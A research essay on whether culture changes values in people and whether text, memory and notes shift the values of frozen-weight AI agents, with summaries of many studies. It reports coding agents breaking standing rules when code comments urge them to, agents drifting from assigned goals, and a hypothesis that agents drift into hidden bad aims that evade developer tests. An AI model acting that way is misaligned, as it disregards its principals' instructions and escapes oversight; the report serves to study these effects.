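Generational replacement changes a society only if something makes the young differ from their parents. Schools could do this, but their effect is hard to isolate because governments usually rewrite textbooks when much else is changing too. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new politics textbooks for pupils entering senior high school. They did so in different years, which provided an unusually clean test of the textbooks' effect. Official documents stated that the reform should give students "a correct value system".

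Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013 for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Within a province that had switched curricula, they compared students who entered school just before the change with those who entered just after. They then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not yet switched. This rules out both a province's usual opinions and a nationwide trend among younger students as explanations for the result.

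Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and regarded China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and unrestrained democracy. The share who rated their trust in local government 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher among these students than among those who had used the old books, before adjusting for province or year group. The students had left school about one to four years earlier, so the effect lasted beyond their exams.

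The students may have been repeating what they had learned to say, but their answers varied widely, and the effect was no different among more cautious students. Only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates took part, and students at an elite university may respond to textbooks differently from other people.

The new books mostly changed students' beliefs. How honest officials are and how well markets work are at least partly questions of fact, and a student who changes her mind about them may still want the same things as before. Concern for the environment, another of the government's aims, is a better test of values because the survey asked students whether they would give up income to protect it. The new books had no significant effect on this concern, and the estimates went in the opposite direction from what the government intended. Students who used the books did not identify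 significantly more with the nation either. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. These students were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits their distrust of markets, but they were not significantly more active in politics.

### A class on eating meat

An experiment with university students comes closer to measuring values, because it measured what they bought. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or, as a control, giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a video and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers later obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

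Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the control group. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the control group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that meat purchases showed no sign of recovering over the two months of monitoring.

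In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), the same three philosophers had 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism and showed half of them footage of factory farms. The share of students who thought it was unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not they had seen the footage. Meat purchases fell again, though receipts were available for only 113 of these students.

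The students' behaviour and stated opinions both changed, but it is less clear that they came to value anything new. The argument they read starts from the premise that causing pain without a good reason is wrong, which most of them presumably accepted already. Someone who stops buying chicken after learning how farms treat chickens has applied a value they already held to a new fact. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected most of the change came from social influence, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned that they were vegetarians. His co-authors attributed more of it to reasoning.

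The experimenters could have separated these explanations by first teaching every student the same facts about farming, then giving only half of them the moral argument and recording what they ate when alone. Even a lesson that mainly supplies facts can have an effect that lasts for years. In a separate experiment, Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a talk on meat and climate change, and those students were still buying less meat than a control group three years later.

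### Pilgrims chosen by lottery

The Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, changes people more through shared experience than through lessons. More Pakistanis apply to go than can travel, so the government allocates many of the places by lottery. The economists David Clingingsmith, Asim Ijaz Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed about 1,600 applicants for the 2006 Hajj, including both winners and losers of the lottery. Because chance decided who went, the two groups should have been alike before the pilgrimage.

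Five to eight months after the pilgrimage, the winners prayed and fasted more than the losers and relied less on local religious customs such as amulets. They were more likely to regard different ethnic groups and Islamic sects as equal, and more likely to accept education and jobs for women. They also thought better of people of other religions, although they had met only Muslims in Mecca. The researchers found little sign that pilgrims had gained formal religious knowledge, and attributed the change to mixing with Muslims from all over the world.

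These were adults, many of them middle-aged, and their views had shifted for at least several months. That is hard to reconcile with a strict version of settled dispositions. It is reasonably consistent with the panel surveys, though, because very few people in those surveys had probably spent weeks among two million strangers from other countries.

The study gives good evidence that beliefs and religious practice changed, though the practice is self-reported. A pilgrim who saw Indonesian women praying beside men may have learned that Islam permits more than his village had told him, which is a change in belief. The warmer view of other religions is harder to explain this way, since the pilgrims had learned nothing new about Hindus or Christians. It may reflect a general increase in goodwill, and goodwill towards strangers is a value if it guides what people do for them. Pilgrims did not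 have to give anything up for a Hindu or a Christian in the survey, so it could not establish that goodwill guided what they did.

### What learning does to the brain

Whichever route culture takes, it has to change people physically. A person's genes stay almost the same from birth to death, but the connections between nerve cells change. Experience can strengthen a connection by repeatedly activating it, and lasting memories involve the growth of new connections. In the 1980s Craig Bailey and Mary Chen studied sea slugs that had learned, through repeated shocks, to withdraw sharply from a touch. The trained slugs' sensory cells had about twice as many connection points as those of untrained slugs.

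Culture also changes human brains. Writing is about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a part of the brain for reading it. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. The better a person could read, the more strongly a patch on the left side of the brain responded to written words, even in those who had learned late. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire followed trainee taxi drivers in London through the years they spent memorising the city's streets. Those who qualified had gained grey matter in a region important for memory, while those who failed had not.

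Genetic stability therefore cannot by itself show that people have kept the same values. Learning keeps altering the brain that genes build, and if it alters the parts that govern wanting, two people with identical genes can end up wanting different things. The slugs learned how strongly to avoid something, and the Mexican villagers learned to enjoy chilli without any change in their genes. Both cases count against the sharp division a defender of fixed motives could draw, in which learning alters skills such as reading and navigation but leaves the basic drives alone.

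## What text can and cannot alter in an AI agent with frozen weights

Learning changes a human brain, but reading a text does not change the model behind an AI agent with frozen weights. The agent can still behave quite differently if someone adds a page to its notes.

### A fixed function with a changing input

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine which output each input produces. Developers usually leave the weights unchanged after training, partly because retraining is expensive.

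An agent is a model of this kind with an ordinary program around it. The program assembles the context from instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes that look relevant. The model then produces text, the program carries out actions such as sending an email, and the agent may save a new note for later. An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action:

probability of action a = π(a | θ, c)

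Here θ stands for the weights and c for the context. If θ is constant, identical contexts always give identical probabilities, so any lasting change in how the agent behaves has to come through c. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that writes and revises its own instructions, shows where memory enters:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(n | s, M) × p(a | s, n)

In this formula, s is the situation, M is the whole memory, and n is one note in it. The term μ is the chance that the program retrieves that note, and p is the chance that the frozen model takes the action after reading it. The sum runs over all the notes. Experience changes M, and therefore which notes the model reads, but it does not change the function p.

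The agent in *Memento-Skills* was 13.7 percentage points more accurate on GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants, and 20.8 points more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, than a version whose notes did not develop. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, explain such gains by comparing notes to a shopping list. A list does not improve the shopper's memory, but it replaces recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising it. Notes likewise give the model an easier version of its task.

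A defender of fixed motives would expect this, since the notes supply means and need not change what the agent seeks. But the formula does not separate skills from values. A note about what matters enters the context the same way as a note about where to find a file.

### What a note does inside the model

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of blocks. In a typical block, an attention layer combines information from earlier tokens into a list of numbers for the current token. A small network then multiplies this list by a grid of weights, W, and processes the result further. A note in the context changes the numbers that W multiplies, but not W itself.

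Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that one can describe the note's effect in another way. Let a be the attention layer's output without the note, and a′ its output with the note. The block produces exactly the same result if one removes the note and adds this to W:

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

The formula is easier to follow with single numbers instead of lists and grids. If W is 3 and the note raises the attention output from 2 to 4, the network receives 3 × 4 = 12. Without the note, a weight of 6 would give the same result, because 6 × 2 = 12. So the note has the same effect as adding 3 to the weight, although the stored weight is still 3.

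Dherin and colleagues checked the full version of their result in a ten-layer transformer that predicts numbers from examples. The two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. When they retrained the network on the same examples, the weights also moved in a direction similar to the one the formula gives. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the proof to every token and block and to more realistic layers, but it also tested the result on number prediction, not language.

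The change to W is only an equivalent description of what happens, and no computer carries it out. The required change differs from token to token, so in general no single set of new weights reproduces a note's effect exactly. The equation also holds for any text, even in a model with random weights that has learned nothing. The result therefore does not show that an agent learns from its notes much as a brain does.

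The proof shows that a note can affect a given response just as a change in the weights would. This defeats the simple argument that text cannot change values because it leaves the weights alone. But the equation is the same whether the note contains a fact, a procedure or a moral opinion, so it cannot show which of these has changed the agent's behaviour.

### How far text can reach

Text can only bring out behaviour that the weights already support. A model that had learned nothing but chess moves would not become vengeful after reading about a feud, because nothing in its weights would connect those words with revenge. Developers can also deliberately narrow the range of behaviour that text can bring out. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes an attempt to change a model so that a chosen character is difficult to bring out, even with explicit instructions to adopt it.

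Models that learn from human writing can represent a very wide range of motives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes giving a model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference to protect his own ambitions. To predict stories like this one, a model has to represent what many kinds of people want, including people its developers would not want it to imitate.

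The agent is in some ways like Tooby and Cosmides's jukebox, which plays only the songs already stored in it. But the agent can also use examples in its context to pick up a pattern that never appeared in its training, though perhaps only the kinds of pattern its training equipped it to learn.

### Genes, or genes and upbringing together

Whether an agent with frozen weights is a good test of how culture affects people depends on what its weights correspond to in a person. They might correspond to the genome, since they stay the same while everything else varies. They might also correspond to the genome and upbringing together, which would make the agent like an adult who forms no new memories and relies on a notebook.

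| In the agent | If the weights are like genes | If the weights are like an adult mind |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Evolution | Evolution and upbringing |
| Frozen weights | What a baby inherits | An adult's knowledge, habits and values |
| Stored notes | Everything a person learns | A notebook |

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prefers to compare the trained model to an adult. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the code engineers write to the genome, and training to learning within a lifetime. He adds that an adult who stopped learning would be like an amnesiac, because people keep updating what they know even in the middle of a conversation.

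Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) also separates evolution from learning, and it gives culture a large role. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. If people pass on even one part in ten thousand of what they learn through culture, he calculates, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He describes culture as better training data for the next generation's brains. Because AI developers do not throw away billions of steps of learning between small improvements, he thinks human evolution provides no evidence about how suddenly AI will advance.

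The history behind Pope's argument is disputable. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, through imitation and teaching, so this ability may not be what set humans apart. Culture may have mattered more because ideas began to spread and compete across many brains at once. If nobody knows which explanation is right, it is hard to say what the AI equivalent would be.

Still, his description of culture as training data helps explain the weights. During training, a language model learns French, manners and the case against slavery from human writing, whereas a baby inherits none of these. A trained model is therefore more like an adult than a baby, so an experiment with notes cannot show what culture could do to a mind that had only its genes.

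Frozen weights resemble genes in one respect. Each new session starts from the same weights, much as each generation of village children starts out disliking chilli, and any change has to come from outside each time.

A man with severe amnesia shows why the case is difficult. He reads in his notebook, in his own handwriting, that he gave up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse, so he orders beans instead. He may do so because the note makes him care about the animals, or because he trusts his own earlier decisions, as he already did before writing the note. If he would follow any instruction in his own handwriting just as readily, the note has probably not given him a new value.

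### The case that memory changes what an agent seeks

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that agents will get better memories because employers have little use for a worker who cannot learn on the job. Such agents will also accumulate beliefs that affect how they apply their values. For example, an agent might conclude that "people" covers some animals or AI systems, and save that conclusion. It would then act quite differently while keeping the same aim of being helpful and harmless to people.

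By the definitions used here, this is mainly a change of belief, like that of the grandchildren who learned that whales can suffer. The distinction between a change in what an agent believes and a change in what it seeks matters even for what Herd calls "effective alignment", or how well an agent's conduct fits what its developers want, because it affects what would undo the change. Evidence against the new belief should bring back the old conduct if only the belief has changed, but should make much less difference if the agent has come to seek something new.

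In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe a more direct change. Their imagined agent has months of memories and sometimes reflects on moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to something, such as democracy, has shifted, but it doesn't know why. They consider the hypothesis that enough small changes will eventually lead such systems away from their developers' aims, even if developers keep removing those that fail a fixed set of tests.

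They mainly argue that an agent may have far more ways to hold and hide bad aims than to hold good ones, so random changes will tend to produce hidden bad aims. They also give reasons to doubt this. An agent must be in a very particular state to hide bad aims well, and one that drifts quickly is likely to get caught. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, the share with good aims fell with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 100 rounds to 1,000 lowered the share about as much as going from 10 to 100, because the survivors were increasingly those that drifted slowly.

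Clymer and colleagues judged the hypothesis probably false for the agents of the time, though they thought it might describe more powerful ones better. Much of their argument also concerns repeated changes to the weights. If the weights are frozen, only the notes can drift, and developers can read and delete those. Finding a bad goal in the notes is easier than finding one among billions of weights, but it may still be hard if the agent has written thousands of pages.

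### The case that text only selects a role

On the opposing view, an agent's values are stored in its weights, and the context only determines which of them it expresses. Marks and colleagues provide much of the basis for this view. They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from its training text, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how an AI assistant behaves. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes personas as stable profiles with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.

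*R²A* (2026) separates the choice of a persona from what that persona does. In simplified form:

probability of an action = Σ (probability of a persona, given the context × probability of the action, given the persona)

Text can make an agent much harsher without changing the characters it has learned to imitate. A hypothetical refund agent has learned to imitate a patient clerk, who approves 80 per cent of doubtful claims, and a suspicious one, who approves 20 per cent. Normally it acts as the patient clerk nine times in ten, so it approves 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 per cent of these claims. After reading a note about thieves, it acts as the patient clerk only four times in ten, and approvals fall to 44 per cent.

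Whether the agent's values have changed in this example depends on what one counts as the agent. The weights still compute the same function, but that doesn't settle the question, just as Stigler and Becker's constant tastes didn't settle it for people. Although the function really exists in a frozen model, its existence doesn't tell us whether the agent will seek different things next week. To predict that, it makes sense to treat the model and its memory together as the agent.

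The claim that text only selects a role is more informative if it means something behind the personas has aims of its own. Some writers picture the model as a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Others compare it to an operating system that runs characters but has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any aims outside its personas.

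In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task. They found a pattern of internal activity in each model that predicted its scores. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, they then strengthened this pattern for one task in a pair and weakened it for the other. The chance that the model chose the first task went from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent as they varied the strength of this intervention, so the pattern affects the model's choices.

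Text also changed the pattern. After instructions such as "you adore cheese", shifts in the pattern had a correlation of about 0.95 with shifts in the models' choices. In Gemma, harmless tasks normally scored 4.52 higher than harmful ones, but when the prompt called for an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. A separate program that represented only the meaning of the text still rated harmless tasks higher, so the reversal was probably not just a reaction to the wording.

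These results count against the idea that a prompt changes only what a model writes and leaves its preferences the same. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of a common set of preferences behind the seven personas they tested. One might expect such a set if a single hidden agent were playing every persona. But a model may favour cheese only because it is following an instruction in the prompt. The shift might then come from a steady tendency to follow instructions, just as the man with amnesia might follow anything in his own handwriting.

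### A core that prompts hardly move

If an agent's values are stored in its weights, text should be unable to change some of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Have Values?* by giving 106 models 150,000 survey-style queries each. They scored the answers on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values and compared the results with those of about 95,000 people. The more advanced models clustered tightly near or beyond the edge of the human range, and Zhang and colleagues call this cluster a value core.

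They distinguish the core from its expression:

v = C(P, E)

The values a model expresses depend on its weights, the prompt and any reasoning it writes before answering. The prompts put models in situations that varied in economic pressure, social pressure, danger and hierarchy. They had the largest effect on power, stimulation and hedonism, and little effect on benevolence or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Reasoning made models about 12 per cent less sensitive to the situation overall, but more sensitive to danger.

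This is useful evidence that text does not move all values equally, but weaker evidence for a core of values that text cannot change. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as its stable preferences across contexts, so a shift caused by a prompt counts almost by definition as a change in expression rather than in values. Part of their evidence for persistent inner preferences comes from a test of predicting which emoji belonged to a tweet, and repeating a wrong emoji hardly shows a moral commitment. Their results for power are also hard to reconcile. Situations shifted it easily, yet in two small models prompts had so little effect on power and some other values that the researchers recommended retraining.

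Most importantly, the models only answered questions, without giving anything up. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) suggests looking at what an agent has a stake in, meaning what it changes its behaviour to protect. A stake that comes from explicit instructions, such as a rule for scoring points, lasts only while the instructions are in the context, whereas one that comes from training persists across contexts and may be unintended. Many real instructions create stakes that depend on both. An agent told to "get a good deal" must rely on its training to decide what a good deal is and how much the other side's interests matter.

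### Four tests and three notes

The definition of a value suggests four tests for whether a note has changed one:

1. The change spreads to other tasks where the same thing is at stake.
2. It survives a cost, so the agent gives up something else it seeks.
3. It resists contrary text that adds no new facts and carries no special authority.
4. It persists between sessions.

The refund agent can show how they work. In this version it deals with customers who report that a parcel never arrived. It counts an honest customer's loss as 10 and the shop's cost of a refund as 6, and it thinks half the claims are honest. A refund scores 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so it refuses. Now someone adds one of these notes to its memory:

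- **Factual:** "The courier often marks parcels as delivered while they are still in the van."
- **Procedural:** "The van's location log is under Tracking. Check it before deciding."
- **Evaluative:** "A customer's loss should count for twice as much as it has so far."

Each note leads to more refunds. The factual note raises the agent's estimate of the chance that a claim is honest to 0.8, so a refund scores 2. The procedural note lets the agent tell honest claims from false ones and pay only the honest ones. If the agent accepts the evaluative note, an honest customer's loss counts as 20 and a refund scores 4. The shop's manager sees only the number of refunds, so he or she cannot tell which note the agent has read.

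Testing an agent's values by adding a penalty to an action can mislead if the agent's beliefs and abilities also differ. Suppose each refund delays other work the agent is trying to finish, which takes 3 off the score. With the procedural note, the agent will still pay an honest claim because 4 − 3 is more than zero, although its values haven't changed. The experimenter should therefore use a claim for which the log is missing and the agent knows there is exactly a one in two chance that the claim is honest.

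| Note in memory | Ordinary claim | Claim with a known one-in-two chance | Same claim, with the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Factual | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Procedural | 4 if honest, −6 if false | −1 | −4 |
| Evaluative | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Only the agent with the evaluative note still pays the refund. To test whether the change extends beyond refunds, the experimenter could ask the agent whether to warn buyers about a kettle with a loose lid when the warning will lose the shop some sales. The courier's habits and the van's log are irrelevant to this choice. If the agent now gives customers' losses twice the weight, it should be more willing to send the warning. If only its refunds change, it has probably treated the note as a rule about refunds.

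Testing the agent with contrary text needs similar care. If the agent reads that the courier has fixed its scanning, the factual note should stop affecting its decisions, since a sensible agent responds to evidence. The evaluative note should still affect them after a customer remarks in passing that shops matter more than shoppers. But the agent might hold on to the evaluative note only because it trusts its own memory. The experimenter can check this by substituting an arbitrary note, such as one that gives extra weight to customers whose surnames begin with B. If the agent defends that note just as firmly, the value it holds steadily is deference to its notes.

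Whether a note changes an agent's values also depends on the direction of the change. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to shift benevolence in the models they tested, so a note telling an agent to halve the weight it gives customers' losses might fail where one telling it to double that weight succeeds. Experiments that measure such shifts therefore need to test both directions.

Persistence is the easiest test to pass, because all three notes will still be in the file tomorrow. The test is more informative if the experimenter deletes the evaluative note after a month but keeps the case summaries the agent has written since. If the agent still favours customers, the change no longer depends on the original sentence. Deleting the summaries as well would restore the old behaviour in any frozen model, because the weights and context would be as they were at the start, so this result cannot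 show that the agent's values never changed. A person who lost all memory of the past twenty years might also return to the opinions of their youth, even though the later opinions had been their own.

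## Experiments on whether context and memory shift an AI agent's values

Deleting everything an agent has written always restores its old behaviour, so researchers must study its behaviour while the text is still there. They have measured what agents say after a debate, which instructions they break under pressure, and what they carry from one session to the next. Few of these experiments make the agent give anything up, so it is often hard to tell whether it has a new value, a new belief, a role it is playing or a change in ability.

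### Debate, persuasion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models questions, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again. Some models debated another model, or went through ten rounds in which it tried to persuade them, on moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. Others read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did their own research online, and answered 51 survey questions before and after on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

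The experiments also tested behaviour. For example, a model whose answers supported veganism might have to choose a restaurant. Some models described what they would do, while others picked software tools to complete a task. A separate model judged which position each choice reflected. The table shows how often answers and actions changed.

| Model and activity | Stated views changed | Actions changed |
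|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The models' stated views and actions often didn't change together. After a debate, GPT-5's stated views changed more than its actions, while the opposite was true of Claude Sonnet 4. During persuasion, stated views changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. The smaller percentages are hard to interpret because models generate text partly at random and would change some answers if asked the same question twice. But the changes in stated views after reading were towards the politics of the text.

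Geng and colleagues call all of these changes in belief, but they use "belief" more broadly than this report does. Some probably were changes in factual belief, since facts changed GPT-5's stated views more than anything else did. But appeals to values, social norms, empathy and prominent supporters also each changed more than 60 per cent of those views, so GPT-5 seems to have been easy to persuade in general.

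A further test suggests that facts in the texts do not fully explain the changes. On ten of the political topics, the researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each topic. Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90 per cent of its answers after reading conservative texts, compared with 90 per cent when it read them whole. It may have been continuing in the voice of the book it had just read, which would be a change of role. The researchers asked their questions immediately afterwards, with the text still in the context, and switching sides had no consequences for the models. The experiment therefore shows that a model's positions are easy to change, but not that the model acquired new goals.

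*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) examined what happens when the context keeps repeating a claim. On some questions, enough repetition was bound to change the model's answer, but on others no amount would. The questions that resisted repetition differed between models, so a model's weights limit how much repetition can change its answers.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that patterns of activity inside a model also change as a conversation goes on, strongly in larger versions of Gemma 3 and hardly at all in the smallest one tested. But an "opposite day" exercise also produced such changes, so they can occur when a model is playing a game as well as when its views change.

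### Coding agents told to act against their training

Making two values conflict is a better way to look for them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and then twelve programming requests in random order. The rule favoured convenience over security, efficiency over security, or usefulness of data over privacy. One rule required the agent to write passwords into the code to make testing easier. Other agents got the reverse rule, which forbade this.

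In some runs, the code also contained comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning that outside auditors had found a critical privacy failure. The researchers ran each combination ten times with each of three models and checked the resulting code automatically.

When GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check to save time, and comments urged it to break that rule, it was doing so in every run by the ninth request. It followed a rule to release users' data without anonymising it when there were no comments, but almost always broke the rule when comments urged it to. Haiku 4.5 also abandoned that rule and the one about passwords when comments pressed it to. Comments opposing rules that protected security or privacy had little effect on either model.

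Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception. It broke a privacy rule after complaints in comments that anonymising the data made it less useful, and it told the user it was doing so.

This pattern looks like a constraint set by training. Suppose, for illustration, that obeying the rule is worth 5 to an agent, preventing a security breach 8 and preventing a delay 4. Comments then raise the agent's estimate of the chance of either harm from a quarter to three quarters. The expected worth of breaking the rule to protect security rises from 2 to 6, which is more than 5, so the agent breaks it. The expected worth of breaking the reverse rule to save time rises only from 1 to 3, so the agent keeps obeying it. The comments change what the agent believes about the risks, but its values stay the same and determine which comments succeed.

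If this is right, the agents drifted because of values they already had, not because the text gave them new ones. Training would then make some changes much easier than others, as an evolved bias might in people. Grok's behaviour suggests that different training produces a different bias, and that concern for privacy is not inherent to language models.

The comparison is fair only if the comments were equally persuasive in both directions, which is hard to arrange. A warning about regulators is a stronger reason than a remark about slow software, and the warning may lead an agent to conclude that the company's lawyers have overruled the original instruction. Some violations may also have been mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly left out the required passwords even without hostile comments, but a model used to check for clear intent found none in those cases. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge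 that their codebases were small and their rules somewhat contrived.

A record of past behaviour can shift an agent's goals even when arguments don't. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to reduce emissions. Over 30 rounds, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted towards the environmental goal, but the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, with its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to maximising profit.

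The models that kept drifting were probably following the pattern in their context. The environmental case had not persuaded them, since they had resisted it for 30 rounds on their own. Limited ability and unclear instructions also contributed. In a related test, several models put new money into profitable companies but failed to sell the green shares they already held. GPT-5 mini had similar trouble until the instructions made explicit that the whole budget included existing shares.

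The newer models resisted pressure that moved GPT-4o-mini, so results from 2025, including the large shifts in GPT-5's stated views, may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### A tedious job and a note to the next session

Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment by the political economist Andrew Hall and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen on whether an agent's working conditions affect its political opinions. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C", a member of a team of four who had to summarise a technical document. Half the time the manager accepted the work quickly, and the other half the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without saying what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manners and whether workers who performed poorly risked being replaced.

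Each agent then rated political statements from 1 to 7. Those given the repetitive job expressed less faith in the system, by about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Their ratings shifted most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Only Sonnet also became noticeably more supportive of labour unions and redistribution. Unfair pay and a rude manager had no large effect on any model.

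The effect sounds bigger in standardised terms, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation for Sonnet. A small shift can produce that figure when answers vary little between sessions. If the standard deviation is half a point, for example, the shift is 0.3 of a point.

In a follow-up, agents each wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves, and new agents with the easier version of the job received these notes. New agents who received notes from the repetitive job still expressed less faith in the system, on average. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the work. In one, a Gemini agent advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

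The follow-up had only 320 sessions, and the researchers call it preliminary. If the result holds up, it shows that a shift in stated attitudes can outlast a session without a change to the weights. But the shift carried over only through what the new agent read about the old one's experience. A note about arbitrary managers is also evidence about how fair such workplaces are, so the new agent may simply have updated a belief.

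Role-play is at least as plausible an explanation. Hall told Wired that repeated rejection may push a model into the persona of someone with a very unpleasant job, and Futurism quotes him as saying that this "is happening at more of a role-playing level". Some agents' writing also showed that they knew they were in an experiment, so they may have supplied the opinions the situation seemed to call for. Since the agents only answered questions and wrote short opinion pieces, nobody knows whether the disgruntled ones would have worked less hard or treated anyone differently. The researchers say they plan to look into this.

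### Notes about the user

Agents keep notes about their users more often than about their own grievances, and notes about users can affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 scenarios in which an agent chose settings for a professional task in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The agent's memory held stories from the user's private life. In one scenario, a user who skims novels needed to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent could check the data quickly or thoroughly.

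The researchers compared each agent's choices with those it made without any memory. They calculated:

degradation rate = important settings that changed for the worse / all important settings

Across eight models, the rate was between 0.38 and 0.83 when the stories suggested a trait such as impatience or thrift, and between 0.05 and 0.12 when the stories were neutral and of similar length.

These are worst cases by design, because an automated process rewrote each scenario in up to four attempts to find the version that misled GPT-5.2 most. The stories could also share words with the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped in stories written for other scenarios, the excess over the neutral rate fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Shared wording therefore explains much of the effect in GPT-5.4 but little of it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

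The agents were probably still trying to suit the user but misjudging what the user would want at work, rather than becoming impatient themselves. Measurements inside one model, Llama 3.3, support this reading, because the stories pushed its internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to behave impatiently. The agent in effect treated a fact about someone's leisure as an instruction for work.

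Memory software can make the mistake more likely. Dabas and colleagues tested three widely used systems, which often left out the personal setting when they stored a story, so a taste for skimming novels might be recorded as a general preference for speed. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes a similar exaggeration. After a user made a passing remark in an unrelated chat, five models wrote notes mentioning anxiety, numbers or forms in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without the remark.

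The exaggerated notes had little effect on later answers. The models left out important information slightly more often, by 3 to 14 percentage points. For three of the five, the difference from the same chat without the remark could have been due to chance, and only DeepSeek clearly acted on the supposed trait. An agent's notes can therefore exaggerate a preference without a matching change in its behavior.

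Notes about a user can also affect how a model reasons about questions with no checkable answer. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that such notes shifted the values models appealed to in their written reasoning by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But the measure covers only written reasoning, and a model may write differently for different readers while recommending the same thing.

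Whether an agent saves a claim to memory can depend on how the user presents it. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), an agent program called Hermes-Agent saved a claim in 57 per cent of runs when users presented it as a procedure and in 23 per cent when they presented it as a personal opinion. For another program, OpenClaw, the figures were 77 and 7 per cent. Agents that save notes this way will accumulate far more know-how than opinions about what matters, although the opinions led to errors in later tasks almost as often as claims about facts did.

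### What repeated summarising loses

When an agent's context fills up, the program running it usually has the model summarize it, then discards the rest. After many rounds, the agent is working from summaries of summaries. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical example, not an experiment, to illustrate how a mild preference could grow stronger with each round. Researchers have much better evidence that summaries lose rules.

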